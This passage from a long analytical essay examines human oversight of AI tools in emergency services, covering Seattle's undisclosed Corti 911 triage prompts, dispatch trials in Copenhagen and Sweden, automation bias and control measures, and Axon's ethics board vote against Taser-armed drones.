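"Secretly" slightly overstates what the department did. Corti had advertised its work in Seattle for years, and The Urbanist described a list of 42 AI pilots in city government that included Corti as a fire department test. But the list classed the pilot as completed and described it partly as audio analysis of non-emergency calls. A resident who found that entry would have been unlikely to guess that the software was listening to every 911 medical call. The department also had no notice about it on its website, where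 one would not have delayed callers.

The city never assessed the software under its surveillance ordinance. "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review," said Jevan Hutson of the University of Washington. The department might have claimed the exemption for information that people knowingly provide, but the city had already applied the ordinance to other fire dispatch software. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), a report for the city auditor, examined the department's computer-aided dispatch system, which recommends what type of unit to send. The unassessed software listens to callers and recommends a nurse, so it seems to need the same review.

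Lombard answered the criticism by saying, "The dispatcher still has the ultimate authority." He described the department's approach as conservative and said patients' confidential information was not at risk. A Corti spokesperson said trained dispatchers made every decision under the department's protocols, and the software supported their clinical judgement without replacing or overriding it. The company also said it doesn't own Seattle's data and may not use it to train models for other customers. These are reasonable answers to fears that a machine is refusing people ambulances or that Corti is exploiting their calls, but they don't address whether the prompts are accurate, or equally accurate for everyone.

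Outside opinion varied. Bender and Muldowney, who write a newsletter critical of AI, presented the story as news from "AI Hell". Bill Schrier, a former head of the city's technology department, expected AI triage to spread because it would improve the service. The computer scientist Franziska Roesner thought nobody could yet tell whether the software helped or harmed callers, which seems right given how little the department had measured.

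Lombard promised that the department would be open about AI from then on, and Mayor Katie Wilson's office said it was developing a public framework for governing AI. According to GeekWire, the administration would also assess whether existing uses served the public good. That review would be useful because a tool already in use had been missed under the ordinance.

### The August 2026 assessment of a different Corti product

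Lombard gave AI note-taking for ambulance crews as an example of the new openness, and the city has published an impact assessment for it. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes what crews and patients say to each other. It does not cover the 911 prompts, so nobody can cite it as evidence that the city has reviewed them. The department was using Corti's AI in three ways, with very different levels of disclosure:

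| Use | Began | What the AI does | Notice to patients | Published assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call audits | Around 2019 | Checks whether dispatchers asked the right questions | None | None by June 2026 |
| Live prompts | December 2023 | Suggests sending a caller to the nurse line | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
| Corti Assistant | Pilot planned from August 2026 | Transcribes conversations at the scene and picks out medical facts | Spoken, with a right to refuse | 31 August 2026 |

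Before starting the app, a crew member tells the patient something like "We will be using a transcription technology to supplement our record taking." If the patient objects, the crew doesn't use the app and notes the refusal. For unconscious patients, the department relies on implied consent, the legal principle that someone who can't speak would probably want help. That principle makes sense for treatment, but someone who would want to be resuscitated might not want software to transcribe the event.

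The suggested notice also promises that none of the patient's information will be stored or accessed outside the place where the official medical record is kept. Elsewhere in the assessment, the department explains that Corti stores the transcripts in its own cloud until their deletion date, while the official record is in separate software called ESO. The promise is therefore inaccurate as worded, even though Corti's staff need the department's permission to look at the data and the company doesn't train its models on it. The notice also leaves out that a language model will process the transcript, which some patients might care about more than the transcription.

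The checking steps are more thorough. Crews still write their own notes, which remain the authoritative account. An emergency medical technician corrects the transcript against those notes. The language model then extracts facts such as blood pressure and medicines, with links to the source passages. The technician checks this extract too and pastes it into the patient's record by hand. Corti's app has no direct connection to the record, so an error can enter it only if a person puts it there.

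In the risk section at the end, staff acknowledge that the transcription and the language model may create inaccurate records, and that errors in healthcare can be "life impacting". They rely on crews to catch errors and on doctors to correct any that remain. They also recommend asking crews for feedback before and after the pilot, and involving unions where appropriate. These measures are sensible, but the section gives no error rate at which the department would stop. It also doesn't cover whether the app understands some accents less well than others, though the technology officer had raised accents as a risk of AI on 911 calls seven years earlier.

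The pilot may also make it hard to show that the app saves time, because crews have to take notes as before and then check a transcript and an extract. This double work is right for a trial, provided the department doesn't treat a tired technician's quick approval as proof that the software was accurate.

The assessment also may not have appeared before the first patients heard the notice, since the department planned to start the pilot in August and the assessment is dated August 31. The assessment is still much better than what callers got. An equivalent document for the live prompts would have told residents when the AI was listening, what it recommended and who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

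### The council's questions in September

Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, called in fire officials in September 2026. Chief Scoggins stressed that dispatchers decided whether to transfer a call. Another council member, Rob Saka, welcomed this, saying that humans must remain in the loop "end to end". Neither Scoggins's answer nor Saka's approval covered how often dispatchers disagreed with the prompts, or how often they were right to.

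Kettle pressed harder on what happened after a transfer. He pointed out that the city couldn't know whether Hogan's experience was unusual because it no longer tracked waits like hers. According to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, Scoggins replied that tracking was up to AMR, since these were lower-level emergencies and "they are now out of our system". Kettle answered that residents who call 911 want to know whether help will come and how long it will take. He later called better oversight of nurse-ordered ambulances "the main to-do item".

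The department may struggle to do this quickly, because its contract with AMR has years to run and the company would have to agree to any change. When asked about reopening the terms, Scoggins said, "We haven't asked that question. We can ask that question."

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program's effectiveness, but didn't immediately give details. The case has lacked an independent evaluation from the start. To assess safety, the researchers will need to know what happened to callers after they reached a nurse. Since the city doesn't track the waits, they will have to get that information from AMR, which has an obvious interest in the results, or from hospital records.

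### The November report and calls to suspend the prompts

In November The Seattle Times revealed the technology officer's 2019 memo. Her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to the report that The Daily Chronicle reprinted. She wrote the memo four years before the live prompts began, so the department had plenty of time to act on it, and her advice about informing the public would have been easy to follow.

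*Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem* (Beekman, 2022) reports a similar complaint from a former manager at the city's 911 call centre. He said he had warned colleagues that the centre was flagging some addresses as dangerous on the basis of possibly wrong information. The practice allegedly contributed to a man's death from a heart attack, and was still in use more than a year later. The manager was in dispute with the city over his treatment, so his account may be one-sided, but it describes the same weakness. A service that relies on its own staff to find problems also needs someone with the power to make it act on their warnings.

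After the memo came out, experts called on the department to suspend its use of the AI until a public evaluation was complete, according to FireRescue1. The published figures suggest that a suspension would put little pressure back on ambulances, though the department could object on that ground. If the 4,600 ambulances that nurses ordered in the year were for most of the callers they assessed, they handled between 4,600 and about 9,200 callers. If the prompts caused the whole 32% rise and it lasted, about a quarter of those callers, or three to six a day, reached a nurse because of the AI. Fewer than half of the callers avoided an ambulance trip, so if the extra callers were like the rest, switching off the prompts would add about three trips a day at most.

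The department could also hide the prompts from dispatchers but leave the software running, as in the silent trials that Dash and colleagues recommend for high-risk tools. Researchers could then compare the hidden prompts with the dispatchers' decisions and the patients' outcomes. This would have been fairly easy before December 2023, when the AI was already analysing completed calls, but it still seems better than continuing to send prompts of unknown accuracy.

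### What each position can claim from Seattle

Supporters of public approval have the strongest evidence. For more than two years, callers had no way of knowing that AI was listening, and the department became more open only after a newspaper asked questions. The hearing and the promise of a public framework both followed the disclosure. But Seattle already had one of the more demanding surveillance laws, which made no difference because the city didn't apply it. The council had also welcomed the nurse line in 2022 without learning about the contract terms that exposed patients to long waits. Approval by elected officials helps only if someone must show them the whole arrangement, including the parts that don't involve AI.

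An ethics board might have reached the same conclusions as the technology officer, who identified the main risk alone and in good time. The department had advice but no obligation to respond to it, and the public didn't learn of the memo for seven years. A board that could publish its recommendations would have been harder to ignore, but the case gives little reason to think a board bound to secrecy would have achieved more than she did.

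We can learn less from the case about designing software with responders. The department's lead dispatcher praised the software in one of Corti's promotional videos, but that doesn't show how far dispatchers shaped the prompts. Dispatchers clearly differed about when to use the nurse line, and the department tried to reduce the differences with software. Meeting with them to ask why they differed might have worked better, and might have revealed that some avoided the nurse line because they knew how long patients could wait. Those meetings would also have needed someone like Hogan, who had experienced the wait herself.

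Emergency services can fairly argue that the ambulance shortage was real and that dispatchers kept the final say, at least formally. Beekman's reports from June and September describe no caller harmed by a prompt. In Fort Worth and Washington, D.C., officials built stronger safeguards into their nurse lines, so emergency services can make careful decisions on their own authority. Seattle's fire department would have a better claim to that authority if it could say what happened to the callers it transferred.

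## Does a human with the final say stay in control?

Seattle's fire department defended its 911 prompts by saying that dispatchers could ignore them without penalty. All four positions on review rely on some version of this promise. Ethics boards recommend human approval, design teams try to keep commanders responsible, lawmakers require trained overseers, and emergency services point to their dispatchers' authority. But a person with the final say may add very little judgement of her own, either because she approves whatever the tool suggests or because she dismisses all of it as noise.

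A person in control accepts most correct suggestions and rejects most wrong ones. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. A dispatcher who follows 95% of prompts may be over-reliant or may have a very good tool, and telling which requires checking which prompts were right.

### The Copenhagen trial

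*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the randomised trial in which dispatchers did little better with cardiac arrest alerts than without them. The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, so its software is much older than today's speech recognition and language models, but few later trials have examined the same problem.

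The software analyzed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The software flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of these. They then removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had started resuscitation before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with an alert and 90.5% of those without (p = 0.15), and took about 1.7 minutes on average to do so in both groups. By a rough calculation, the true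 effect on recognition could be anything from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7, so the trial didn't establish whether the alerts help.

Yet the software caught 85.0% of all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers caught 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and regret not training them more. Their figures suggest other reasons too.

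One is that the alerts could add little. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so even following every alert could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point gain the researchers had sized the trial to detect.

Also, about 82% of the alerts dispatchers saw were false alarms. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its alerts. A dispatcher could do little with such an alert except keep asking questions. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised an arrest 20 seconds later. When the alert was suppressed, they recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Most dispatchers seem to have carried on as usual and recognised the arrest when they would have anyway.

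One of the trial's authors was Seattle's medical director, Michael Sayre, whose department introduced its live prompts almost three years later.

### How much obedience is worth

The benefit of an alert tool depends on what dispatchers do with its alerts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a service takes 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 involve cardiac arrests. Its tool flags 85% of the arrests and 2.5% of the other calls, so dispatchers see 850 true alerts and 2,475 false alarms. Without the tool, they would miss 250 arrests. If the tool's errors are independent of theirs, it flags 85% of those 250, or about 212. Only these alerts can help, because dispatchers would recognise the other flagged arrests by themselves. So about one alert in 16 correctly identifies an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed.

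If dispatchers act on a fixed share of alerts and can't tell true alerts from false ones, the number of extra arrests they recognise is that share multiplied by 212. The table also shows a less favourable case, in which dispatchers miss all 150 arrests that the tool misses, so the tool flags only 100 of the 250 arrests that dispatchers miss.

| Share of alerts acted on | Extra arrests recognised if errors are independent | Extra arrests recognised if errors overlap fully | False alarms acted on |
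|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 20 | 495 |
| 80% | 170 | 80 | 1,980 |
| 100% | 212 | 100 | 2,475 |

Human and software errors probably overlap a lot. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers without alerts missed 9.5% of the arrests the software had flagged, while dispatchers missed 22.5% of arrests overall. The comparison is rough because of the trial's exclusions. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reports that a later analysis found the Copenhagen software often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally, or faced a language barrier. All of these could also mislead a dispatcher, which is a plausible explanation for the overlap.

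Human judgement could also reduce the false alarms in this example. If dispatchers acted on 80% of the true alerts but only 20% of the false ones, they would still recognise 170 extra arrests, with 495 false alarms instead of 1,980. But recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival. Puticiu and colleagues cite international registries in which between 3.1% and 20.4% of patients treated by ambulance crews survived.

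False alarms may burden ambulance services less than you would expect from their number. In Copenhagen, nearly two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls received the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would have increased ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens by 2.7%, which a service with spare ambulances might reasonably accept.

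### When the prompt suggests sending no ambulance

A dispatcher who accepts a wrong suggestion to send no ambulance leaves the patient worse off than if there were no tool, while ignoring a correct cardiac arrest alert means the patient gets the same response he would have had without it.

Suppose the same service uses a tool that suggests sending no ambulance to 10,000 callers, 200 of whom need one. Without the tool, dispatchers would send ambulances to 180 of those 200. If they accept 20% of the suggestions without noticing which are wrong, 36 of those 180 patients get no ambulance. If they accept 80%, 144 get none. Dispatchers who follow the tool 80% of the time instead of 20% would find up to 128 more cardiac arrests in the first example, but would leave 108 more patients without the ambulance they need in the second.

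The service is also less likely to find out when dispatchers wrongly accept a suggestion to send nobody, because no crew sees the patient. It may learn of the mistake only if the caller rings back or someone follows up. When dispatchers act on a false cardiac arrest alert, the crew discovers the error on arrival.

The example assumes that 2% of the suggestions are wrong. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments. The studies it covers defined these errors differently, and none reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI. These rates are only a rough guide to how often a "no ambulance" suggestion would be wrong, because the studies counted errors as a share of all assessments, including those that recommended urgent care.

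### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They included 18, of which only the Copenhagen trial and a more recent Swedish one were randomised. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied moments when several patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. Nurses had already decided that each patient needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

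The ambulance dispatcher selected the patients on a screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated at highest risk, and in the other half it showed no recommendation. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had assessed the patients before choosing a patient.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who later had the highest or joint-highest National Early Warning Score, a measure of how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the tool and 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

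This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a partly random method, and they acknowledge that using a different random starting number could change whether the result is significant. They also stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. A gain of this size is plausible, but it needs another trial to confirm it.

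The tool's influence on dispatchers is much clearer than its benefit. Dispatchers who could see its choice picked the same patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who couldn't. The tool therefore seems to have changed about 27 decisions in every 100, with a net improvement in about six. Some dispatchers may have tried to get around the randomisation. Of the 350 comparisons that dispatchers abandoned before sending an ambulance, 200 had been assigned to the group without advice.

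Several differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers were so willing to follow the tool. They asked for its advice and got it when they had to choose which patient went first. In Copenhagen, the alert arrived in the middle of a conversation and was usually false. The Swedish decisions also had lower stakes, since all the patients were still due to get an ambulance.

Studies outside live dispatch have similarly mixed results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who could see an AI assistant's suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three more often than doctors who couldn't. They may also have adopted some of its wrong suggestions, but that effect was not statistically significant. Comparing the two groups helps separate automation bias from cases where doctors make the same mistake as the software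 on their own.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports shorter waits and fewer errors with AI-assisted hospital triage than with two standard systems, in groups of 6,000 patients each. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

Lee and colleagues also describe a test of a language model, GPT-4o Mini, on written dispatch scenarios. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, rising to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Newer models may do better, but the pattern is a problem for human control because people and software disagree most on cases that also divide experts, where it is hard to say whether an override was right.

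### Prompts, confirmation and second opinions

An advisory prompt is the lightest form of control because it adds a suggestion and leaves the decision with the person. It works if the person notices it, has time to consider it and can compare it with something else they know. It typically fails when staff learn to ignore it after false alarms, or stop checking it after a long run of good advice. Changing when the prompt appears may help without the extra misses that a higher threshold causes, but choosing the moment requires knowing the work well. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed dispatchers at a critical care hub to find out whether AI support would be useful there at all and, if so, at which step.

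Mandatory confirmation means that nothing happens until a person approves it, so the tool can't act unnoticed, but people easily start approving by reflex. If 98 suggestions in 100 are correct, the person confirming them meets an error once in every 50 clicks, and she learns from the other 49 that checking is a waste of time. Confirmation also takes seconds that a patient in cardiac arrest may not have. A service could require it only for suggestions that reduce help, and make refusing these easier than accepting them by asking the dispatcher for a short reason only when she accepts.

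People who form their own judgement first can compare it with the tool's advice. A dispatcher might record "ambulance" or "nurse line" before the software shows its suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this order to calculate a "switch rate", the share of disagreements in which people drop their own answer for the AI's. Psychologists call steps that make people think before they see or accept advice "cognitive forcing functions". A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), reported that these can reduce over-reliance.

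When staff must enter their own answer before seeing the tool's, the typical failure is that busy staff enter anything just to see the tool's answer, or defend their first answer because they have committed to it. The method also works better for decisions that can wait. A dispatcher can make up her mind before seeing a nurse line suggestion, but holding back a cardiac arrest alert would defeat its purpose.

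Showing uncertainty and reasons should help people decide which suggestions to question. SAPEA notes that a human who must approve each action has real authority only if she can understand the advice and question it. In Sweden, the mark was red when the software's confidence was high and orange when it was low. The software's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed the two colours almost equally often (81.7% of red marks and 80.3% of orange ones). They may have read both colours as signs of urgency, or not known how much less reliable orange was.

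Confidence figures can also be misleading. A tool is well calibrated if, among the calls it rates as 80% likely to be arrests, about 80% are. Lee and colleagues' review included 11 studies that developed new models, and none of them checked calibration. SAPEA warns that some AI models are overconfident, particularly when conditions differ from those in their training data.

Clinicians don't always want to know how well an AI tool performs. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) surveyed 19 clinicians about AI advice on treating severe injuries. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment, but only three wanted information about the system's performance. In later interviews, one physician said a label of "medium risk" would make him ask, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others valued seeing the patient data behind the advice. A short display of the two or three facts that most influenced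 a suggestion is probably more useful during a call than a probability, if staff have already learned the tool's error rates.

A second human check can catch what one tired person misses. The Swedish dispatchers had to confer with the nurses before sending the ambulance. But as with Rotterdam's new officer, the check loses much of its value if both people have seen the tool's answer. With the tool, the median time from comparing the patients to sending an ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. The advice may have settled some difficult choices quickly, or cut short the conversations meant to test it. It isn't clear from the trial which happened. Recording the nurse's opinion before she sees the tool's advice would help.

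Two checkers may also each assume the other is responsible. Nurses interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* had only a vague understanding of their own responsibilities when triage involved AI. A service should therefore tell the second person exactly what to check, for example whether anything the caller said contradicts the suggestion.

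### Limits, logs, drills and stopping

Restricting a tool's scope in advance limits the harm it can do, even if a dispatcher follows every suggestion. The Swedish software could compare only adults whom a nurse had already judged to need a low-priority ambulance. It couldn't send anyone to a nurse line or delay a patient who needed lights and sirens. Dispatchers also left out cases in which distance or conditions at the scene mattered more, such as a patient at risk of hypothermia outdoors.

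Limits on which patients an AI tool may be used for tend to fail gradually, because success with easy cases creates pressure to try harder ones. Spangler and colleagues suggest that services may safely pursue similar tools for higher-risk patients, although they acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the tool works for those patients. A service could prevent this gradual expansion by requiring a separate trial and approval for each new group of patients.

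Override logs record when staff reject the AI's advice, so that the service can find out whether the staff or the AI was right. A log of only rejections would miss automation bias, because the harmful cases are wrong suggestions that staff accepted. Lee and colleagues want services to document the AI's output, any override and the final decision. The record also needs to include the patient's outcome.

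*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a pilot of disaster alerts in which the system logged each recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Municipal staff had worried about who would be responsible for wrong advice, and the logs increased their trust, which they rated at 4.4 out of 5. That rating is encouraging for adoption, but it doesn't show whether the advice was accurate.

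Like BRIDGE's responders, physicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* were wary of such records. They worried about the legal consequences if they rejected a recommendation that stayed in the patient's file. Services can reduce this fear by reviewing accepted suggestions as closely as rejected ones, and by judging staff on what they knew during the call.

Training should teach people when the tool fails as well as how to use it. Drills without the tool, which the Dutch focus groups also wanted, keep staff from losing their skills. Kates and Martuscello argue in *Keeping humans in the loop* that emergency managers must still be able to work manually, partly because many of the most capable systems need a network connection. In the Copenhagen trial, for example, the servers were too small and the software failed to process about a quarter of incoming calls. Dispatchers who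 had come to depend on it would have struggled with those calls.

Drills with deliberately bad advice can reveal automation bias directly. In the experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 clinicians heard spoken reports of simulated trauma cases, averaging 91 seconds, and then had 30 seconds to decide. Each clinician received 12 recommendations, three of them intentionally wrong. The researchers warned them that the system could make mistakes but didn't say how often. A dispatch centre could run similar drills and count both the wrong suggestions people accepted and the correct ones they rejected. The usual weakness of drills is that people look harder for errors when they know someone is testing them than they do late in a night shift.

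A stop procedure specifies who can switch the tool off, on what evidence, and how work continues afterwards. A dispatcher needs to be able to stop using the tool during a call, and a supervisor needs the authority to withdraw it from every desk. Lee and colleagues recommend fallback procedures for poor audio, interruptions, low confidence and disagreement with the software.

These procedures often fail because nobody notices when it is time to stop. In the Swedish study, a committee regularly compared the software's risk scores with patients' vital signs. Early on, it saw signs that the model might be getting worse, and the researchers retrained it on newer data. A service can also cut so many staff that it can no longer manage without the tool, even if it is still allowed to switch it off. SAPEA found that human oversight of crisis tools was not consistently put into practice or tested under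 stress. A service could test it by switching the tool off on a busy evening, with extra staff on hand, and measuring how waiting times change.

### Which tasks people should keep

All these methods apply once someone has decided which tasks to give the tool. SAPEA approaches that decision by listing what humans, machines and AI each do better, an idea that goes back to Fitts in 1951. Its evidence review divides the work roughly as follows.

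| Area | What AI does well | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and forecasting | Find patterns in weather, satellite and sensor data, especially for frequent hazards | Interpret anomalies, add local knowledge and notice when the future may not resemble the past |
| Assessing damage | Scan large numbers of satellite and drone images quickly | Judge whether sources are reliable, spot disinformation and decide what needs checking |
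| Making decisions | Compare options under many constraints | Weigh values against each other, understand the politics and keep authority over the choice |

SAPEA would keep AI out of moral trade-offs, unprecedented crises, decisions that depend on local knowledge, and work that depends on human trust. It also warns against handing over as many tasks as possible. Many people and machines have to work together in a crisis, and giving the machines more independence can make people lose track of events. People who routinely delegate hard choices may also get worse at making them.

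Parts of this division may not last, because SAPEA relies partly on work from 2015 to show that people are better at judging sources, and AI has improved enormously since then. The argument about moral choices is more durable because it concerns who has a mandate to make them. Even a system that reasoned well about who should get the last ambulance would not be answerable to residents in the way a medical director or a council is. SAPEA also admits that there seems to be no evidence yet on how much human control different uses of AI in crisis management need.

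*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) presents results that seem to favour giving AI more independence. The researchers split a disaster assessment into five steps. The first three assess social media posts for whether they are informative, what kind of need they concern and how bad the damage is. The last two assess damage from satellite and drone images. At each step, one program gives every possible answer a confidence score, and another chooses an answer or requests more data. The researchers trained the second program with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer and a penalty of 1 for requesting more data.

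The AI was right 88% of the time, compared with 63.3% for 61 people who had experienced disasters. Dcruz and colleagues describe this gap of about 25 percentage points as 38.93% higher accuracy, which is a relative figure. Some of the advantage came from the structure, since always choosing the answer with the highest confidence score would have been right 82% of the time.

The comparison is weaker evidence about professional responders than it might appear. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and only 12 of the 61 were people involved in rescue or relief operations, whom they call stakeholders. The others were volunteers and victims. Participants labelled posts and pictures on a website after a short tutorial, whereas the AI had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same datasets. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have been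 familiarity with how the datasets' labellers applied the labels.

The AI was also weak where mistakes could matter most. The program that sorted posts by need found only 51% of those about affected individuals, a category that included injured, dead and missing people. Asking for more data is often the right decision in a real emergency, but the AI trained to make decisions never did so, while people did about 10% of the time.

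SAPEA would give AI pattern-recognition tasks such as deciding whether a picture shows a destroyed building anyway, so the two sources conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dcruz and colleagues did not test human control, because all the participants worked without the AI's help and never saw its scores. A fair test would compare people alone, AI alone, and people who receive the AI's advice and keep the final say.

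In the Swedish trial, dispatchers chose correctly in 62.5% of cases alone and 68.3% with the tool's advice. Spangler and colleagues estimate that they would have reached 72.2% by always following the tool, so human discretion may have lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on this narrow task. However, the 72.2% depends on people having first decided which choices the tool was fit to advise on, because dispatchers had already removed the cases in which a patient's location or surroundings should override the medical risk.

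## Can an advisory board stop a tool? The vote on Taser drones

Someone has to decide which tasks to give a tool before people can supervise it well, and an ethics board can usually only advise on that decision. Axon's board gave its firmest advice in May 2022, when it voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Less than three weeks later, Axon announced that it was developing such drones.

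### Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire from a distance. Nine former members and staff of the Policing Project later described the review in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). A subcommittee did research, questioned Axon's staff and drafted recommendations, and the full board considered the idea for more than a year. Axon eventually agreed to a full public report on the decision.

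Members quickly dismissed some uses, such as controlling protests and patrolling the border, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. They concentrated on the use they found most persuasive, in which a drone would carry a Taser to someone with a knife or gun while officers stayed back. The Taser 7 reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually have to be closer to hit their target reliably, so they may keep their distance from an armed person and shoot instead. Board members with police experience recalled people their departments had shot who might have been saved by such a weapon.

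The board designed the most careful pilot it could, then voted on whether Axon should run it, assuming the company would adopt every safeguard. This gave the proposal its best chance, since nobody could blame a vote against it on a missing precaution. But it also meant that a year's work covered only one narrow use, and Axon could bypass that work by announcing a different use.

### The safeguards

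Axon had proposed some rules, including a duty to de-escalate when possible and a log of everything an operator did. The board added many more. The drone could never carry a firearm or fire by itself. A human had to decide on each shot and could not give a standing order, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the police force's policy. Any software that helped aim the Taser would need a public, independent audit for racial and other bias.

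A police force would need approval from its legislature before using ION. One member dissented and thought an internal policy was enough. That policy would forbid every use it did not expressly permit. Officers would have to be at the scene and try to calm the situation first, unless the suspect posed an imminent threat. They would also need to see both the drone and the suspect before firing, unless doing so endangered them. Each use would lead to an investigation and a published report, and the public would eventually see the video.

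Axon would train operators, vet its customers, and disable the weapon if a force misused it. Members discussed selling ION as a service, which would make it easier to switch off. The company agreed to limit the pilot to the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

Like other mandatory confirmation steps, the lock can fail because a supervisor watching a tense standoff may approve by reflex. The board also required high accuracy but declined to set exact benchmarks, so nobody could have said beforehand which test results would rule the product out.

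### Would drones replace gunfire or add to the use of force?

Police in the United States shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and every board member agreed that a weapon that replaced some of those shootings could save lives. But police had used Tasers on children, people in handcuffs and people who had resisted only verbally. A drone might make such uses easier because the operator would see a figure on a screen. Scholars of military drones fear that this can weaken a sense of responsibility.

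US law judges an officer's use of force partly by the danger the officer reasonably perceives, so an officer who is out of reach has less justification for using it. The board thought police departments might therefore need new rules. Distance could also give officers time to wait and talk, but a drone that made it easy to end a standoff quickly might discourage them from using that time.

Members wanted to know whether ordinary Tasers had increased the use of force, and Axon agreed to pay for a review of the research. It found only three studies that could say much about cause and effect:

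- In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and they did not use their guns less. Incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
- In Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers in place of intermediate and more serious force, but they were in a training exercise and faced no danger.
- In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers than on shifts without them. The researchers hadn't randomised which officers carried the weapons, so the more aggressive ones may have volunteered first.

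None of these studies involved a drone. Friedman and colleagues cite a copy of the review dated December 2022, seven months after the vote, so members may have voted without its final findings.

A pilot would have had to measure both how many shootings the drones prevented and how many people police shocked unnecessarily. In an invented example, police face 100 standoffs with armed people. Without drones, they shoot five people and end the other 95 standoffs without force. With drones, they shoot three and fire the Taser at 30. Two fewer people are shot, but police shock 28 others who would have given up anyway. Axon could describe all 30 shocks as successful uses of a less lethal weapon, but a critic could object that 14 of them were unnecessary for each shooting avoided.

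The number of drone firings can't settle this argument, because it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The board wanted Axon to collect data on accuracy, use-of-force rates and the outcomes of cases, but its published safeguards include no comparison group. A pilot would have needed at least the following data, ideally with drones available on randomly chosen shifts:

| Question | What the pilot would need to record |
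|---|---|
| Does the drone replace gunfire? | Every standoff where officers could have used it, including those that ended peacefully, and every shot fired at a person |
| Does it add force? | All uses of force, on shifts with and without a drone |
| Do officers follow the rules? | Video of each firing, judged by someone outside the police force |
| Who bears the risk? | The age, race and apparent mental state of each person, any weapon, and all injuries |

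Even with these data, a short pilot could easily have missed the benefit. Axon later estimated, without explaining its analysis, that police could have used a drone in 57% of fatal shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Suppose police would normally kill 20 people a year across the pilot cities, and the same number across a similar group of cities without drones. If drones prevented 57% of the deaths, the pilot cities would have about nine, and a year's data might be barely enough to distinguish that difference from chance.

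But a drone has to be charged, close by and able to reach the person. If it prevented only a quarter as many deaths, the pilot cities would have about 17 deaths, and researchers would need more than 35 years to have a good chance of confirming the difference. They could detect an increase in lesser force much sooner. If the cities recorded 2,000 uses of force a year and drones added 10%, as Tasers did in Chicago, researchers would probably notice the extra 200 within a year. Counting all shots fired at people, not just deaths, would reduce this gap in detection time but probably not eliminate it.

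### Eight votes to four

Barry Friedman, who chaired the meeting, told The Record that the vote was the board's most fraught. Members each gave their view, argued, and then voted.

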